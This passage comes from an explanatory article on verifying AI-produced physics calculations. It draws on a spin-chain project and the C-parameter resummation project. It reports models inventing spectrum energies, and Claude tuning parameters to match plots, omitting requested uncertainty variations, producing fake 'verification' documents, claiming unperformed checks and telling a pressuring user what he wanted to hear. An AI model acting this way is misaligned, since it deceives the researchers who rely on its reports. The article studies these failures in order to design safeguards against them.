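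Known values can also be wrong. *A Closed-Form Expression for the Gravitational Radiation Rate from Cosmic Strings* compared a new formula with earlier published results and found disagreements in a number of cases. A mismatch with a published value is therefore a reason to check both calculations, and a second known case can help show which is wrong.

### Planting a convention error

A checker can find out which errors a check can detect by introducing a mistake on purpose. Testing rival formulas puts the mistake only in the candidate, so comparison with any good reference will reveal it. To imitate a common-mode error, the checker has to put the mistake in the shared starting point, so that it affects every part of the check that uses that starting point. The table shows the effect of three such changes on the square loop.

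| Planted mistake | Formula for I against quadrature | Total power against 44.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 instead of 32 in the prefactor | passes | 22.18, caught |
| π² instead of π³ in the prefactor | passes | 139.4, caught |
| α = 45° instead of 90° | passes | 53.3, caught |

Planting a mistake takes little effort, but the checker has to think of it first, and some changes require rerunning the reference. It is also worth investigating when changing a convention has no apparent effect on the output. In the muon calculation, replacing the metric of relativity with that of ordinary four-dimensional space should have changed −24 to +24. FORM would have returned +24 both times, which would have shown that it was not using the metric.

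## Models that run their own checks

When a language model derives a formula, writes the check, runs it and summarizes the result, the user may see only the model's statement that the two numbers agree. That statement can be false even if the reference calculation is accurate and independent.

The Bayesian formula for agreement needs one more term to allow for this. Let r be the probability that a model reports agreement for a wrong formula when an honest comparison would have shown a mismatch. Then

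P(right given reported agreement) = p / (p + (1 − p)(q + c + r))

As before, suppose that p = 0.5, c = 0.02 and q is negligible. If the model always reports honestly (r = 0), a report of agreement raises the probability that the formula is correct to 98 percent. With r = 0.1 the probability rises only to 89 percent, and with r = 0.5 to 66 percent. If the model reported agreement for every wrong formula, the probability would stay at 50 percent. Computing more digits or improving the reference calculation doesn't reduce r.

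### Invented energies in the spin-chain project

Pozsgay and Vona asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro to solve three quantum spin chains with no published solution. The first is related to a well-known chain, though not obviously, and would make a good undergraduate exercise. The second behaves differently to the left and to the right, and could be a master's project. The third has interactions among four neighbouring spins, which makes it an advanced project for a PhD student.

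The method, called the Bethe ansatz, treats each down spin in a row of up spins as a particle. On a ring, the particles can have only certain momenta, which are the solutions of the Bethe equations. The energy is the sum of the particles' individual energies. In the first chain, with its coupling constant set to 0.6, a particle of momentum p has energy

E(p) = 4.8 cos p − 4 sin 2p

For two particles with momenta p and −p on a 12-site ring, the Bethe equations reduce to e^(10ip) = −1. The solutions p = π/10 and p = 3π/10 give total energies of 9.130 and 5.643.

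One of the model's typical mistakes was an extra minus sign in the Bethe equations. If the sign is in the factor that describes two particles passing each other, the condition on p becomes e^(10ip) = 1, which allows p = π/5 and p = 2π/5, with energies of 7.767 and 2.967. Exact diagonalization reveals the mistake because it gives only ±9.130, ±5.643 and 0 as the two-particle energies with zero total momentum.

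The model could do this comparison itself by writing Python scripts, running them and analysing the output. But Pozsgay and Vona found that it sometimes invented energies that were not in the spectrum, even after writing and running correct scripts. They saw this only when the derivation contained a mistake that correct numbers would have revealed.

That pattern does not show that the model reported honestly whenever its derivation was right. Whenever the formula was correct, the predicted energies were the true ones, so nobody could have told from the numbers alone whether the model had copied its predictions into the column for exact diagonalization.

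After these incidents, Pozsgay and Vona ran the exact diagonalization with a separate program every time. They wrote part of this code themselves and the model wrote the rest, with cross-checks on shorter chains. The model also wrote the programs that solved the Bethe equations, but in sessions where it had no access to the Hamiltonian, so the predicted energies could not have been calculated directly from it. The paper lists 21 energies for chains of 12 and 16 sites, with one to four particles, and exact diagonalization confirmed them all.

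The number of particles in a check matters because the model also sometimes extended equations it had derived for two particles to any number, without checking all the conditions for doing so. A check with one or two particles could have missed an unjustified extension to three. In the second chain, for example, particles hop two sites at a time, so each stays on odd-numbered or even-numbered sites. When a particle on odd sites meets one on even sites, either can jump over the other. Describing this encounter requires a matrix instead of a single number, and then a second Bethe ansatz nested inside the first.

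The model corrected this mistake after Pozsgay and Vona showed it the numerical mismatches, switching to the nested method without being told to. In the third chain it also found a simplifying structure that surprised them, and they consider the solutions good enough to publish. However, some intermediate formulas were wrong even when the final ones were right. Comparing energies could not reveal those errors, so the two physicists also checked the derivations.

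### Good-looking plots in the C-parameter project

The collision project that Schwartz gave to Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 had more kinds of false check. The project studied the C-parameter, a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shape of the debris from an electron–positron collision. It is 0 when everything flies out along one line and 1 when the debris spreads evenly in all directions. For three particles, its maximum is 3/4, reached when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120 degrees.

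In the simplest approximation, the distribution of C drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. Just above that value, the next approximation is proportional to

A₂ ln²c + B₁ ln c

plus smoother terms, where c = (8/3)(C − 3/4). The logarithms grow without limit as c approaches zero, so the prediction breaks down there. The aim was to repair it by resummation, which adds up the largest logarithms from every order of approximation.

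After some trouble with normalization, Claude's predictions matched the EVENT2 simulation. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 of 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft. The 22 December version of *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that A₂ and B₁ agree with EVENT2 and with earlier work by Catani and Webber.

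Schwartz then read the draft closely and discovered that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude admitted that it had been "masking the problem". Further checks turned out to be false or empty:

- Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band that included variations of three energy scales, called hard, jet and soft. Claude decided that the hard variations were too large and left them out, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.
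- He asked Claude to verify that its formulas reduced to the known result at low order. It produced "verification" documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper.
- In one program, Claude wrote the resummed result as the known result multiplied by a factor that becomes 1 when resummation is off. The program would therefore reproduce the known result in that limit even if the resummation was wrong.

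Claude's most serious mistake was borrowing the central formula from a different physical system. This factorization formula combines a hard function for the initial collision, a jet function for each narrow spray of particles and a soft function for low-energy radiation. Schwartz told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles.

The new function was necessary because a jet's effect on c depends on the direction in which it splits. A jet of mass m that splits into two particles adds 12 sin²φ × m²/Q² to c, where Q is the total energy and φ is the angle between the plane of the splitting and the plane of the three jets. A split within the plane of the jets adds nothing. The average of ln(12 sin²φ) over all angles is ln 3, which puts a ln 3 term into the jet function.

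### Why the simulation could not see the missing terms

The corrected paper, Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, has the same A₂ and B₁ as the December draft. This is possible because B₁ depends only on a combination of the jet and soft functions:

B₁ = −(γ_J + 2γ_S)/2

The numbers γ_J and γ_S, called anomalous dimensions, determine how the jet and soft functions change with the energy scale. Both contain ln 3 terms in the corrected paper, but these cancel in B₁. The table shows the effect of leaving out the ln 3 terms, for five types of quark.

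| ln 3 term in γ_J | ln 3 term in γ_S | B₁ |
|---|---|---|
| included | included | 7.83 |
| left out | left out | 7.83 |
| included | left out | 20.28 |
| left out | included | −4.62 |

EVENT2 would easily expose the last two cases, but it cannot distinguish the first two. The December draft's soft function had a different error from the one in the table, but its B₁ was also correct. B₁ was also a poor test because Claude had reviewed Catani and Webber's paper in one of its first tasks, so it had seen the value its derivation ought to give.

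A consistency condition can distinguish the first two cases. The final prediction must not depend on the arbitrary energy at which the calculation joins the three functions. This requires γ_H = γ_J + γ_S, where γ_H belongs to the hard function. With the ln 3 terms, both sides equal −28.1. If the jet and soft functions lack those terms, the right side is −15.7.

Yet the December draft also claimed to have passed a consistency test of this kind. It reported that a direct calculation of the soft anomalous dimension gave 12C_F + 2β₀, and that this agreed with the condition. The corrected paper also reports a direct calculation that agrees with the condition, but its result is 2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3. C_F and C_A are fixed constants of the strong force, while β₀, which depends on the number of quark types, does not appear in the corrected result. A reader could not have told from the two statements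 of agreement alone which draft was wrong.

### The checks that found the bugs

Schwartz had to tell Claude which standard cross-checks to do, including tests of scale independence and of the low-order limit. Every check revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude took about five minutes for each, whereas Schwartz estimates that a student who didn't know how to do them might need two weeks.

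Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check detailed versions of the calculations. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral after Claude had asserted a result without deriving it. Agreement among all three was a good sign but not sufficient, because Schwartz found terms that they had all missed. This is consistent with the evidence that different models share some errors.

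The published comparison with EVENT2 subtracts the predicted logarithms from the simulation separately for three groups of terms, so that an error in one group cannot cancel an error in another. If a predicted coefficient were wrong, the remainder would keep growing as c approached zero. Instead, it levels off at a constant, 144 ± 3 for the three groups together. The theory cannot predict this constant, so the comparison tests only the logarithms.

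The new uncertainty band includes the hard variations and covers up to 495 combinations of settings. Near C = 3/4, it extends about 15 to 20 percent in each direction. Schwartz says the final plot looks similar to the faked one but is correct, and he takes full responsibility for the paper. He estimates that the two-week project would have taken him three to five months without AI.

### Four ways to report a false agreement

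The two projects contain four different failures. The extra minus sign in the first spin chain, which changes an energy from 9.130 to 7.767, can illustrate all of them:

| Failure | How it could hide the extra minus sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The check never ran | The summary calls 7.767 verified, but no program computed the spectrum | Separate execution |
| The check ran, but the summary is false | The program prints 9.130 and 5.643, but the summary lists 7.767 | Keep the raw output |
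| The model tuned the formula to the check | An unexplained factor of 1.1756 turns 7.767 into 9.130 | Freeze parameters first |
| The check was honest but too weak | The test uses only one particle, where the extra sign has no effect | Plant errors |

Separate execution means that a person, or a program that the model cannot alter, runs the check. The model can still write the script, but someone should read it to confirm that the reference value does not come from the formula being checked. Instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard. Schwartz put rules against skipping steps in Claude's configuration file and found that they helped only a little. Claude still said it had verified things that it had not checked. It had also said it was ready for the second stage of the project after completing only 7 of the first stage's 14 tasks.

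How someone asks for a check also matters. *Theorist Toolbox* cites a 2025 benchmark in which even the best model, given false theorems to prove, produced a "proof" about 29 percent of the time. Schwartz similarly found that Claude, under pressure, eventually gave the answer he seemed to want. Asking a model to compute the ten lowest energies reveals less about the desired answer than asking it to confirm that the energies match.

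If a model ran a check but summarized it incorrectly, the raw output can reveal the error. The output should include the program's inputs and the date, and an ordinary program should make the comparison. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) recommends tracing every numerical claim to executed code and recording whether each figure comes from a simulation, a measurement or the literature.

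Checking a summary against the output requires matching each reported energy to its state, not just searching for the number. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that AI research agents can attach a real number to the wrong quantity. For example, a summary might give 5.643 as the energy for p = π/10. A search would find that number in the spectrum, but it belongs to p = 3π/10. People misreport numbers too. The same paper cites a program that recomputed about 250,000 p-values from psychology articles and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the articles.

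Freezing parameters means fixing the formula, its constants, the test points and the tolerance before anyone sees the reference values. In the example, the factor of 1.1756 makes the first energy correct but changes the second from 2.967 to 3.487, still far from the true 5.643. Checking a second energy withheld from the model would therefore reveal the adjustment. For an uncertainty band, the frozen settings should include which scales will vary and by how much.

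A model may still correct its formula after a mismatch. Replacing a simple Bethe ansatz with a nested one was legitimate because the model could derive the new equations from the Hamiltonian. After any such change, the old test values are no longer held out, so the new formula must be checked against fresh ones. *DualityCert* (2026), which has models repair broken claims that two quantum field theories are equivalent, uses a similar safeguard. Its final test is at least as strict as the tests whose results the model received while working, and stricter for most problems.

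Deliberately adding errors to a result tests whether an honestly run check is strong enough to catch them. For example, someone who deleted the ln 3 terms from both γ_J and γ_S would find that the B₁ comparison still passed, and would know to add the consistency condition.

Planting errors in the spin-chain check could show that the tolerance is too large. Four particles on 16 sites have 1,820 states. If their energies were spread evenly over a range of 20, they would be about 0.011 apart, so any wrong energy in that range would lie within 0.01 of a true one. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the chance of an accidental match would be about 1 in 5,500. Comparing only states with the same total momentum would reduce that chance further.

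The same experiment can measure r if the model isn't told which formulas contain planted errors. A person gives the model wrong formulas that a separate program has already rejected, asks for a check and counts how often the model reports agreement. If it reported a mismatch for each of 30 such formulas, r would be below about 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. That estimate applies only to similar mistakes, and a model may report more honestly on a formula it received than on one it derived.

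### Separate checks in later projects

Later projects in 2026 relied less on the model to check its own work. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a physicist supervised Claude Code through 57 sessions over 12 working days as it built a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The program's nine outputs agree to about 1 percent or better with CLASS-PT, an established code that other researchers published in 2021. Anyone can rerun CLASS-PT, which makes a match harder to fabricate.

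Zhao and Zhao tested model-written code with an external program that reported only the size of any mismatch to the models. This was usually enough for the models to repair sign errors, even large ones. It provided no evidence against their false claims about running time, and some models still expressed high confidence in those claims.

*Solver Agent* (2026) describes a theoretical physics system in which separate language models check the results. Each reviewer receives only the material under review and has its own computational tools, and it tries to derive a result by another route or tests it on special cases. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* likewise recommends hiding the first model's reasoning from the reviewer, since that reasoning can be biased.

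The main model in *Solver Agent* still decides which steps are important enough for this review, so a mistake in a step it treats as routine could get past this stage. A second reviewer therefore examines the full record, repeats spot checks of key quantities and can reject the solution with a list of corrections. The paper acknowledges that a reviewer can miss a defect, just as the model did in the original derivation.
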